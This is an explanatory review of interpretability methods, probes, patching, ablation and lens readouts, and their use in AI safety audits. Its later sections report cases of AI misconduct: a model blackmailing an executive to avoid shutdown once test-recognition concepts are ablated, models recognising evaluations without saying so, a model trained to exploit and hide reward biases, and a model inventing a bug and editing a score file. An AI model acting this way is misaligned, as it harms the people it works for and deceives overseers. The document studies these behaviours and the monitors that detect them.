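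Researchers trained copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a guessing game in which each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and could hint at it but not say it. They then trained oracles to read hidden states from either the original model or one of the copies. When tested on copies trained only on the hinting game, an oracle trained on the original model named the exact secret 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same secret.

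Each oracle's blind spot was specific to its own secret word. When one copy had both secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A plausible reason is that each oracle's secret was present throughout its training. A signal that never changes doesn't help distinguish between answers, so the oracle may have learned to ignore it.

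Bersia and Gaintseva then found that a probe on a late layer of the oracles could still identify which of the five secrets was involved far more often than chance, even though the logit lens often ranked the secret poorly in the same hidden states. The hidden states therefore contained information that distinguished the secrets, but the oracle did not turn it into the right word. Undoing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 partly restored the secret's probability, but undoing the changes to the earliest layers did not. This is causal evidence that the failure comes from how the oracle processes the information, not from missing input.

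Each ordinary copy had one secret, so a probe could succeed by recognising the copy instead of the word. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for the probes they applied to the copies themselves, and it seems to apply to the probes inside the oracles too. The blind spot was also smaller and less regular for copies trained to refuse questions about their secret. The experiment gives a clear case in which a reader's failure to report a secret misleads its user, but it cannot show how common such cases are because it used only five words and one underlying model.

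### Predicting a story and changing it

Information can also be easy to decode without giving researchers any control over the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four open models write 500 stories each. Another model marked the main events and labelled them by whether they changed a character's mind, a relationship between characters, or the world of the story. The researchers then used probes on the hidden state at the end of each event to predict which kinds of change would follow.

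Predictors given the models' hidden states beat guesses based on how common each kind of event was, for at least four events ahead in every model. Some of the information in those states may just be a summary of the story so far. Jung and colleagues also gave similar predictors only the preceding text, converted into vectors by a separate model. The hidden states had a reliable advantage over both main versions of these text-only predictors only when predicting the next event.

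The researchers then steered two models along the direction that predicted a change in relationships. Gemma's hidden states gave the most accurate predictions of the four models, but in a pilot with 30 stories per condition, stronger steering in either direction reduced the share of events that changed relationships, and much of the text degenerated. Steering worked as intended in OLMo, whose hidden states gave less accurate predictions. In a larger test with 100 stories per condition, steering towards events that changed relationships raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength produced larger shifts, but also some stories with no events or with disruptive repetition.

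A different layer or strength might have worked in Gemma, so the failure there does not show that the model ignores what the probe detects. In OLMo, where the intervention succeeded, adding a direction at every step can change which events the model writes even if the model doesn't use that direction to choose events without the intervention. Jung and colleagues do not claim that it does. In their experiment, the better predictor gave less control, so it is hard to argue that something decides what happens next just because it predicts what happens next.

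### What a claim of use has to specify

The position of a reading can matter as much as the layer. Gurnee and colleagues had a model copy a sentence about an old painting while thinking about citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens listed citrus words. At "on", it listed the answer to the calculation. Over many such prompts, when one task appeared among the top ten words at a token, the other also appeared only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the second task's readings came from a separate prompt. Someone who looked only at "ook" might conclude that the model was not doing the arithmetic.

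The range of layers where an intervention works can be equally narrow. When the researchers patched the intermediate result 21 in Claude Opus 4.5, the answer changed only around layer 71, where the lens showed that number. A failed edit at layer 50 would therefore be weak evidence that the model does not use the number.

A claim that the model uses a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a behaviour, a layer and a position. For the Spanish passages, the evidence supports the claim that changing "Spanish" at the question's tokens, in the layers the researchers edited, changes which language the model reports and reasons from. To test whether the model also needs "Spanish" to continue the passage, researchers would still have to make the same swap at the passage's tokens and at the new tokens as the model writes them.

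## How an intervention can mislead

An edit can produce the predicted answer for a reason the experimenter didn't expect, or fail to produce it even though the model relies on the concept. Most of these errors have a known control, often a second edit that would have the same effect as the first if the suspected error were the cause.

### When the vector already contains the answer

Swapping "spider" for "ant" changes Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6". If the "ant" vector includes a little of the "6" vector, the swap may write the new answer into the hidden state without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by also swapping the answers and comparing the layers at which the two swaps work.

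To see why the comparison helps, suppose that each animal's vector includes a tenth of the vector for its number of legs:

v_spider = s + 0.1 v₈

v_ant = a + 0.1 v₆

Here s and a stand for everything else in the two vectors, and s, a, v₈ and v₆ are all perpendicular. If the state holds 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 units of "ant", swapping the animals adds

2.5(v_ant − v_spider) = 2.5(a − s) + 0.25(v₆ − v₈)

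The state also holds 0.3 units of "8" and 0.05 units of "6", so swapping the answers adds 0.25(v₆ − v₈), which is the last term above. If that term alone mattered, both swaps would work at the same layers.

In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. At those earlier layers, the model must be responding to something in the intermediate's vector other than the answer. But the comparison includes only successful trials, and because 17% is a median, the intermediate's vector may still contain the answer on some prompts.

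In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda considers a subtler version of the problem. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might never identify France as a first step. It might recognise in parallel that champagne is French and that the question wants a capital, and add the two together. The vectors would then have this form:

v_France = French + country

v_Paris = French + capital

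On this account, replacing "France" with "China" and replacing "Paris" with "Beijing" would both add (Chinese − French). The two swaps would be the same edit, so the account also predicts that they work equally well at the same layers. Nanda thinks this account is unlikely for Sonnet 4.5 because the two swaps work at different depths.

The same control gave a different result when Nanda's team tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. The team measured how much each swap raised the probability of the new answer. On two-hop facts, swapping the intermediate raised it slightly, which looked like a success, but swapping the answer always raised it more. Nanda attributes this to the facts Qwen could handle, which were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are related in the way just described. Without the answer swap, the team could have reported that it had replicated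 the finding of two-step reasoning.

Of the other results on Qwen, those on translation and misspelled words held up, including the swaps for translation. Nanda also counts word associations as a success, although the scores looked poor, because each prompt allowed only one correct word and related words ranked much higher than others. This judgement is based partly on reading examples by hand. The failures on poetry and arithmetic are weak evidence against the results on Claude, since they may come from the weaker model or from the team's prompts, which it had not refined much. But the evidence for those two tasks still comes mainly from one developer's models.

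Some prompts avoid the problem by design. In the experiment in which Claude chose between A and B, "repeat" led to the answer "A" only because the previous choice had been A. There is no reason for the "repeat" vector to contain "A", so a hidden answer can't easily explain why a swap would reverse the choice. Nanda finds this example particularly convincing. Adding histories that end in B would strengthen the evidence, since "repeat" should then lead to "B".

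### Switching on an unused pathway

An edit can also produce the predicted answer by activating a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this happens in a network small enough to work through by hand. The network takes a number x, computes three hidden numbers and combines them:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

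The network copies its input to its output through h₃. The first number, h₁, follows the input but has no effect on the output. The second, h₂, could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in the state from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The two states, (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), differ along this direction only because h₁ differs. But the patch moves the state along the whole direction, which raises both h₁ and h₂ by 2:

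(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The researcher might conclude that this direction carries the input, but h₃ carries it, and the intervention did not change h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives some milk to someone, and the model has to name that person. It answers "Mary", using information about the order of the names. The researchers looked for this information with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They searched the residual stream after layer 8 and that layer's neuron block, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The block's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity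 have no effect.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the preference is gone on average, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | Neuron block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
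| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the neuron block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, all three patches give consistent results. The researchers defined the disconnected part there as whatever is not used to determine where the three attention heads known to matter most for this task attend. When they replaced the neuron block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction with an even stronger effect, so a patch can succeed in the block without relying on anything the block learned.

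Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information, not as illusions. They apply the test of removing the disconnected part to h₃, the direction that everyone agrees is right in the small network. h₃ overlaps with (0, −1, 2), and changes along that direction don't affect the output because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0. Removing the overlap leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. h₃ would therefore fail the test even though it is the right direction.

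This objection is correct about the small network, but it depends on how the shortened direction is scaled. The standard patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and the shortened direction no longer has that length. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling it to make the failure worse, but calculation gives an output of 5, the full effect. Rescaling the shortened misleading direction also gives 5, since only one combination of the three hidden numbers affects the output. Without rescaling, the shortened misleading direction gives 2.6 and looks better than h₃. The small network therefore shows how a patch can mislead, but the test can't be used there to tell a good direction from a bad one. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this example, because rotating the coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the natural one.

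Wu and colleagues also object to the measure of success. Patching the neuron-block direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. They note that a drop in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50% without changing any behaviour. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name much more strongly than that. Its average logit difference is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6.5 to 1. A single component that lowers the odds this much is worth explaining, even if the predicted name stays the same.

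The neuron block could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues admit that they can't exclude this. They consider it unlikely because, by their argument, nearly every neuron block between two components that pass information to each other should contain a misleading direction, and it would be odd if all those blocks took part. The experiment with random weights supports their view. The two sides agree on where the information is, since Wu and colleagues' own search changed the answer as predicted in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the neuron block. Geiger, an author of the reply, later became a co-author of the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

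Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, since every update at a token's position has to pass through it. Lens swaps edit the residual stream, using vectors that come from a fixed formula instead of a search for whatever changes the answer. Both the location and the formula reduce the risk of activating an unused pathway. A researcher can reduce it further by checking that ordinary prompts differ along the edited direction and that the components known to do the task read from it.

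### When later layers compensate

Removing something the model uses may change its answer very little. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers replaced the output of one attention or neuron block at a time with its output on other prompts. For each block, they compared how far the top answer's logit fell with the block's direct contribution to that logit, calculated with the unembedding matrix.

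Replacing a block's output should lower the answer's logit by at least the block's direct contribution, because later layers also lose any input they took from the block. For most blocks and prompts, the fall was smaller. In some examples where the researchers replaced an attention block's output, a later attention block contributed more than before, and late neuron blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes restored about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against treating a weak ablation effect as evidence that a component is unimportant.

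Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this work to single attention heads and ordinary training text. They measure self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

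Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final vector. Normalisation divides by the vector's length, so it scales up what remains. If the right token has a logit of 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, even if no other component changes its output.

"Repair" suggests that components react to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they are doing what they always do. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons step by step from their value on one statement to their value on a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and measured how much other components contributed to the right answer:

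contribution = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call the number λ the dose. It is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway between the two statements and −1 at the opposite statement's value. If the slope γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning that its support for the right answer grows as the main signal weakens. The researchers found that straight lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well, whereas a component that switched on only after damage would produce a flat line and then a jump. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights.

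They offer this as a single explanation for self-repair, which may go too far. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates two sources of repair in the largest GPT-2. After ten attention heads were removed, repair totaled 0.97 logits. Extra contributions from the remaining components supplied 0.51 of that, and most of the rest came from heads that suppressed the answer less than before. The extra contributions might also grow in proportion to the lost signal, but the weakening of known suppressors does not account for them.

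Removing the backup as well can reveal a component's role. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) first removes a set of heads and then looks for components that have become more important. As a control, it selected, from 5,000 random sets of three heads, the 16 whose removal came closest to doing the same damage. Removing those sets did not reveal the known backups, so the backups respond to the loss of the original heads rather than to damage in general. Holding the normalisation at its original value made the backups easier to identify.

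For the spider prompt, a similar control would remove "spider" and keep its amount at the edited value in every later layer, so that the model can't restore the concept from "webs". These studies removed heads, neurons and whole blocks, not lens vectors, so they don't show how much of a lens edit a model undoes.

### When the vector captures only part of the concept

An ablation can also fail because it leaves most of the concept in place. Suppose that the model stores an amount c of a concept along a direction u, and that the lens vector v has a cosine similarity of ρ with u. Ablating v leaves

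c(1 − ρ²)

along u. If ρ is 0.5, 75% of the concept remains. Steering with a negative multiple of v can remove the rest, but v also points partly in an unrelated direction. To bring the amount along u to zero, the researcher has to subtract 2c of v, which also moves the state 1.73c in the unrelated direction. The unwanted part of the edit is then larger than the concept was. In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda makes the same point in general terms, and expects errors in lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading.

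His team ran into this problem with the Chinese tokens in Qwen that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence". They first noticed these tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line,". The line looks like prose until the break suggests a song or poem, and the words "song" and "poem" appeared in the readout soon after the tokens did. When the prompt made the genre clear, the tokens appeared less and the genre appeared sooner. This suggests the tokens mark the model's attempt to work out what kind of text it is reading.

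Steering away from these tokens made Qwen worse at recognising puns, continuing rhymes and responding to a request for wordplay, whereas ablation had little effect. The vectors may capture only part of the concept, in which case ablation would leave most of it behind and negative steering would remove more. Later layers could also compensate for the ablation, which would produce the same pattern. Or the tokens may merely accompany confusion, and the steering may have damaged the model's ability to use context in some other way.

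The experiment does not rule out this last possibility. The team chose prompts on which the tokens were prominent, used two prompts for each task and sampled 50 responses to each. It increased the steering until just before the model became incoherent, then counted only responses that were coherent and on topic. This filter excludes obvious damage, but the steering could still have subtly weakened the model's ability to notice a double meaning. Nanda calls the results preliminary. Replacing the tokens' amounts with those from a similar but unambiguous sentence would be a gentler test, because the edited state would stay closer to states the model normally reaches.

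### Edits outside the normal range

Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale helps to show how far common edits go. Suppose that the state holds 3 units of "spider" on the spider prompt and 0.5 units on a matching prompt about ants. The midpoint is 1.75, and an edit that leaves x units has a dose of

λ = (x − 1.75) / 1.25

An ordinary swap leaves 0.5 units and gives a dose of −1, the same as on the ant prompt. Ablation leaves none and gives a dose of −1.4. The double-strength swap leaves −2 units and gives a dose of −3. An experimenter who compares ablations on two prompts may therefore unknowingly compare doses of different sizes.

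Small and large interventions can have different effects. Ahmad and colleagues found that the response was linear only between −1 and 1, and that it levelled off below −1. An effect that appears only at −3 is weak evidence about what the concept does at the strengths the model normally uses. Setting a component's output to zero can also be a drastic edit. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing an attention head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head had been contributing to it, entirely because of the normalisation.

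Even a well-chosen strength may not carry over to another model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried these methods on only a handful of models. Many of the 36 showed no improvement, and some got worse. These results are a good reason not to generalise from a success in one or two models, though they don't show how often a lens edit would fail, because none of the methods used J-lens vectors.

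Researchers can guard against these problems by showing the effect at several strengths, including some within the normal range. They can also make edits of the same size along unrelated directions, and check that the model still performs well on tasks that shouldn't depend on the concept. Damage is a good explanation if the answer changes only when the text starts to become incoherent, but a poor one if "6" replaces "8" at a dose of −1 and unrelated edits do nothing.

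### When a mapping can fit any algorithm

Patching and swapping both compare a network with a simpler account of what it does, and causal abstraction makes that comparison precise. The researcher writes down an algorithm, such as "identify the animal, then look up how many legs it has", and chooses which part of the hidden state corresponds to each of its variables. They then give "animal" the value it has on another prompt, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of matching answers is called interchange-intervention accuracy. Wu and colleagues take a score of 100% to show that the algorithm describes the network faithfully under the interventions tested.

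The definition allows a mapping of any complexity, but most researchers use linear mappings because they assume that models store concepts as directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that without this restriction, any network can be mapped to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Their mappings also reached 100% accuracy on sentences like the one about Mary and John, even though the language models had random weights and could not do the task.

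In a simplified example, a very flexible mapping could identify the prompt from the hidden state, because hidden states usually differ from prompt to prompt. The mapping could then determine the animal and replace the state with one that leads to the required answer. The network would pass every test of the hypothesis that it identifies the animal and then looks up its number of legs, even though the mapping had done both steps.

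Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers can learn little from causal abstraction unless they also make assumptions about how networks encode information. More complicated mappings raise accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had the same problem with probes, and used control tasks with random labels to help measure how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself. For mappings, an untrained network with random weights can serve as the control. If a mapping works just as well on that network, its success doesn't show what the model learned in training.

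One response is to require the mapping to work on cases that were not used to find it. Wu and colleagues had already made this argument against a factual-recall experiment in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction could match a trivial algorithm that always returns the second fact's answer. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should fit a direction to many examples and test it on different ones, because success on new facts would be evidence for a more interesting algorithm. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard similarly argue for studying what a system computes together with generalisation and prediction.

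This response is partly convincing, because a mapping that predicts the effects of edits on new animals and new questions is useful even if another mapping fits equally well. But success on new examples can't show that only one algorithm fits, and new examples of the same kind may not reveal that the mapping, rather than the model, is performing the computation.

Lens swaps leave much less room for this error. Each word has one J-lens vector per layer, which is computed from unrelated text and not adjusted to make an experiment succeed. The experimenter still chooses the layers, positions, strength and sometimes the set of words. Trying many combinations and reporting the best one introduces some of the same flexibility, so the experimenter needs to settle these choices before the final test.

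### A convincing set of controls

A strong experiment on the spider prompt would start by swapping "spider" and "ant", which tests a more specific prediction than an ablation does. The swap should work in both directions, turning "8" into "6" on the spider prompt and "6" into "8" on a prompt about ants. It should take effect at earlier layers than a swap of the two answers does. Swaps of the same size between unrelated words should not change the answer, and neither should the animal swap on a question that doesn't depend on the animal.

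The experimenter would then repeat the swap with vectors found in another way, such as average differences between hidden states. For the sum with the intermediate results 21 and 42, Gurnee and colleagues found that such vectors worked at the same depths as the J-lens readings. Nanda thinks this rules out many ways the result could be spurious, since an error peculiar to the J-lens would be unlikely to appear with both kinds of vector. If both kinds also gave the same result on the spider prompt, it would be less likely that the swap depended on an accidental overlap with "6".

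To test whether the model needs "spider", the experimenter would have to remove it with several vectors, suppress it in later layers and block the direct route from "webs" and "legs". If the answer still doesn't change, the model may not need the concept, or the edits may have missed where the model stores it. Swapping the concept for another with the same vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If the answer becomes "6", the vectors affect something the model can use, so it is less likely that the ablation failed because it missed a direction.

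## What a lens reading is worth in a safety investigation

Safety investigators rarely know the right answer or the answer a successful swap should produce, both of which are known for the spider prompt. They may have a transcript in which a model behaved well and a lens reading that lists "fake" and "fictional", and want to know whether the model behaved well because it recognised a test. If it did, the test is poor evidence of how the model would act in real use.

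Developers usually have another language model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* explains why counts of these remarks are hard to interpret. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of evaluations and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. A falling count could mean that a model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of them. High counts are also a problem, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned because the model remarked on tests so often.

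### The blackmail evaluation

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the test where it acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The planned shutdown gives it a motive for blackmail. The lens listed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "threat", "survival" and "preservation" at the shutdown announcement. Just before the model's turn, it listed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder".

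Gurnee and colleagues interpret "leverage" and "threatening" as signs that the model was considering coercion. But Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 unedited runs they sampled, so the appearance of these words did not mean that it would. The words could equally reflect what any careful reader of the emails would notice.

To test whether "fake" and "fictional" mattered, the researchers chose 28 words and fragments, such as "scenario", "benchmark" and "simul", that had ranked in the top 20 somewhere in six versions of the prompt. They ablated the lens vectors for all 28 in the middle layers at every position, then sampled 30 responses to each version.

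| | Unedited | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning calls the scenario a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the ablation had made no difference and the runs were independent, the chance that all 13 blackmail attempts would fall among the ablated runs would be about one in 10,000. In most ablated runs the model still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test is one of the causes of the good behaviour and had concealed a harmful tendency.

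The comparison is only with unedited runs, not with equally large edits along unrelated vectors, so general damage remains a possible explanation.

### What the model writes affects what it does next

In the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda raises a different objection. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and what it writes becomes input for what follows. Ablating the vector for "test" makes the model less likely to write "test", and if it never writes that the scenario is a test of its ethics, it can't act on that sentence. Blackmail could then become more common even if the hidden concept had no role beyond prompting that sentence. Nanda adds that deleting words like "test" from the output vocabulary might also have greatly reduced how often the model mentioned a test.

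The fall from 71% to 3% is therefore weak evidence about what the model recognised. Nanda still expects the ablation to have some effect on blackmail, because the unedited model never attempted it, even in the roughly 52 runs where it didn't mention a test. If not mentioning a test were enough to raise the blackmail rate to 7%, about four of those runs should have included an attempt, and the chance of seeing none would be about 2%. However, runs in which the model doesn't mention a test on its own may differ from runs in which an edit stops it from doing so. For example, the model may refuse on ethical grounds so quickly that it never discusses the scenario. Nanda's conclusion that the effect probably exists but the experiment is confounded seems right.

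Researchers could separate the two explanations by blocking the 28 words in the output while leaving the hidden states alone. If blackmail stayed near zero, the absence of those words from the output would not explain the original result. The researchers would also have to check the transcripts for substitutes such as "staged".

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed a direction from a sparse autoencoder. The J-lens readout of this direction included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". With the direction suppressed, the model called the blackmail scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. This makes an error specific to the J-lens vectors a less likely explanation, but the experiment again measured what the model wrote.

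### Readings that suggest a hypothesis

A lens reading can be useful before anyone has tested it. In an audit of Opus 4.5, an auditing agent invited the model to search for anything it was curious about. The model searched for interpretability research, and the agent returned fake results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model ignored these results and instead reported made-up progress in interpretability.

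At a position inside the search results, the J-lens listed "fake", "injection", "false", "prompt", "fraud" and "poison". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it classified them as a prompt injection. Nanda writes that he would not have thought of this explanation, and he considers the case strong support for using the lens to generate hypotheses. He suspects that a language model given the top ten words from every position would also have found this explanation, so investigators would not need to read the lists by hand.

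The words are better evidence that the model was suspicious than that it omitted the results because it was suspicious. It might also have omitted them to avoid repeating criticism of Anthropic. To test these explanations, an investigator could run the same search with invented results that praise the company, or ablate "injection" and related words, and check whether the model then mentions the results.

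Readings from the audit of Opus 4.6 are harder to use. When the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one, "panic" appeared at the point where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the word "add". When it edited a score file instead of improving the system, the lens showed "manipulation". The transcripts already showed both actions, so the lens adds some evidence that the model knew what it was doing. In a third case, the model silently corrected a tool's wrong output, and "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned that output. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to a system prompt that described tool calls as private. Nanda does not consider these cases strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice, and suspects that using it to monitor for hidden deception would produce many false positives.

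Nanda is more impressed by the results from a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens readouts even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem, but never in those of a comparison model. The logit lens showed neither word. Nanda cautions that such training can leave a model preoccupied with its training topic, so the J-lens may work less well on ordinary models.

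### Scoring evaluation awareness

Gurnee and colleagues checked their score for evaluation awareness, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", against a more expressive method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of language models in which one describes a hidden state in ordinary text and the other tries to reconstruct the state from the description. When they applied an NLA to Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that Opus recognised some tests without saying so.

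Among about 94,000 positions where Opus 4.6 was about to respond, the NLA method had flagged 198 for unspoken recognition. The J-lens score ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one 85% of the time. The two methods agree well, but a monitor that relied on the J-lens score alone would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose a cutoff caught 80% of the flagged positions and 25% of the others, which is roughly what such a score would allow. It would pick out about 158 flagged positions and 23,500 unflagged ones, so only about one alarm in 150 would be at a position the NLA method had flagged.

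A positive lens reading is more likely to reflect real recognition when investigators already know that the transcript comes from a test, because recognition is then more likely even before the reading is considered. Nanda mainly cares about this case, and he writes that a positive reading would moderately raise his estimate that the model had silently recognised the test.

Two readouts can agree and both be wrong. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* therefore trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to give a visible sign of recognition, adding "§" to its answer when it believed it was in an evaluation, while keeping the subject out of its written reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 94%. Telling it that it wasn't being evaluated lowered the share to below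 1% on every set tested this way.

No method predicted the sign reliably. The longer J-lens word list scored higher (median 0.717) than the best probe (0.661) and the best activation oracle (0.632), while Anthropic's two-word score was barely better than guessing. This may be partly because the model responded mainly to exam-style questions, which it would be odd to call "fictional". The result is therefore weaker evidence about staged scenarios such as the blackmail test, but it shows that a word list can fail when it doesn't match how a model recognises tests. One remedy is to take words from the model's own reasoning, as *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* did for its Chinese words about falsehood.

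### An auditing agent with three kinds of readout

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether an automated investigator could use the lens. A copy of Opus 4.6 judged 18 claims about what the model was representing in six transcripts, and could request a readout at any position. Depending on the version, the readout was the top 25 J-lens words from one layer, an NLA description, or sparse autoencoder features. A grader gave up to ten points per claim, half for the right answer and half for the evidence.

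The agent did modestly better with the J-lens than with the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. It did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts, including one from the blackmail test, but much worse on the other two.

In one of these, a user asked for a random odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model answered "42". The agent had to judge whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected a test. The J-lens produced the words "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the agent called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". This caution was reasonable, since "reward" was in the prompt and the words did not show what the model concluded about it. On this transcript, the J-lens version averaged 4.5 points and the NLA version averaged 10.

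In the other case, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m. and the model replied in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka", but the J-lens listed no specifically Russian words at that point. The scores were 6.0 and 9.9.

The right answers came from the earlier NLA study, so the test favours the NLA. Nanda finds those answers plausible but is not certain of them. But independent evidence supports the answer for the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian. They later found faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. The J-lens therefore seems to have missed something real.

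NLAs often invent details about the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely more on general themes, and on claims that recur at several positions, than on any single claim.

### Two assessments of the lens

Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens useful for monitoring because it takes little compute and people can read its output directly. They recommend using it to flag transcripts for review but do not claim that it is sufficient, since a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the lens directions, and a plan might depend on a concept that no single token names.

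Nanda agrees that the lens will miss things, but he is more concerned that it will suggest things that are false. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he recommends running the lens early in an investigation and treating a striking word as some evidence, but not proof. He considers it less useful for confirming a hypothesis and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given case. He adds that almost no interpretability method meets a higher standard, and he wants to use the lens in audits of Google's Gemini.

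The two views are compatible. A tool for choosing which transcripts to read can be useful despite many false positives if they take little effort to review, but a claim about why a model behaved well needs causal evidence.

### What can confirm a reading

Investigators can check a suspicion by tracing the computation with another method. In one case, a calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. A word such as "hiding" might suggest planned deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated how much different features contributed to the answer, and found that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and gave that result more weight than the tool's. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. The model still failed to disclose the conflict, but this evidence makes it more likely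 that it trusted its own arithmetic than that it planned to deceive.

An intervention is more convincing when the model can't write out its reasoning first. In the test that asked the model for an odd number, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states, and added the difference between them at one token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. It answered with only a number, so the edit can't have worked by suppressing a remark about rewards, which was Nanda's objection to the blackmail result.

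Investigators can also change the prompt. When Gurnee and colleagues compared evaluation prompts with versions rewritten to look like real use, the J-lens score was lower for the rewritten versions in all 11 sets, and clearly lower in eight. If harmful behaviour were also more common with the rewritten prompts, that would link the score to the behaviour, provided the rewriting left the task unchanged.

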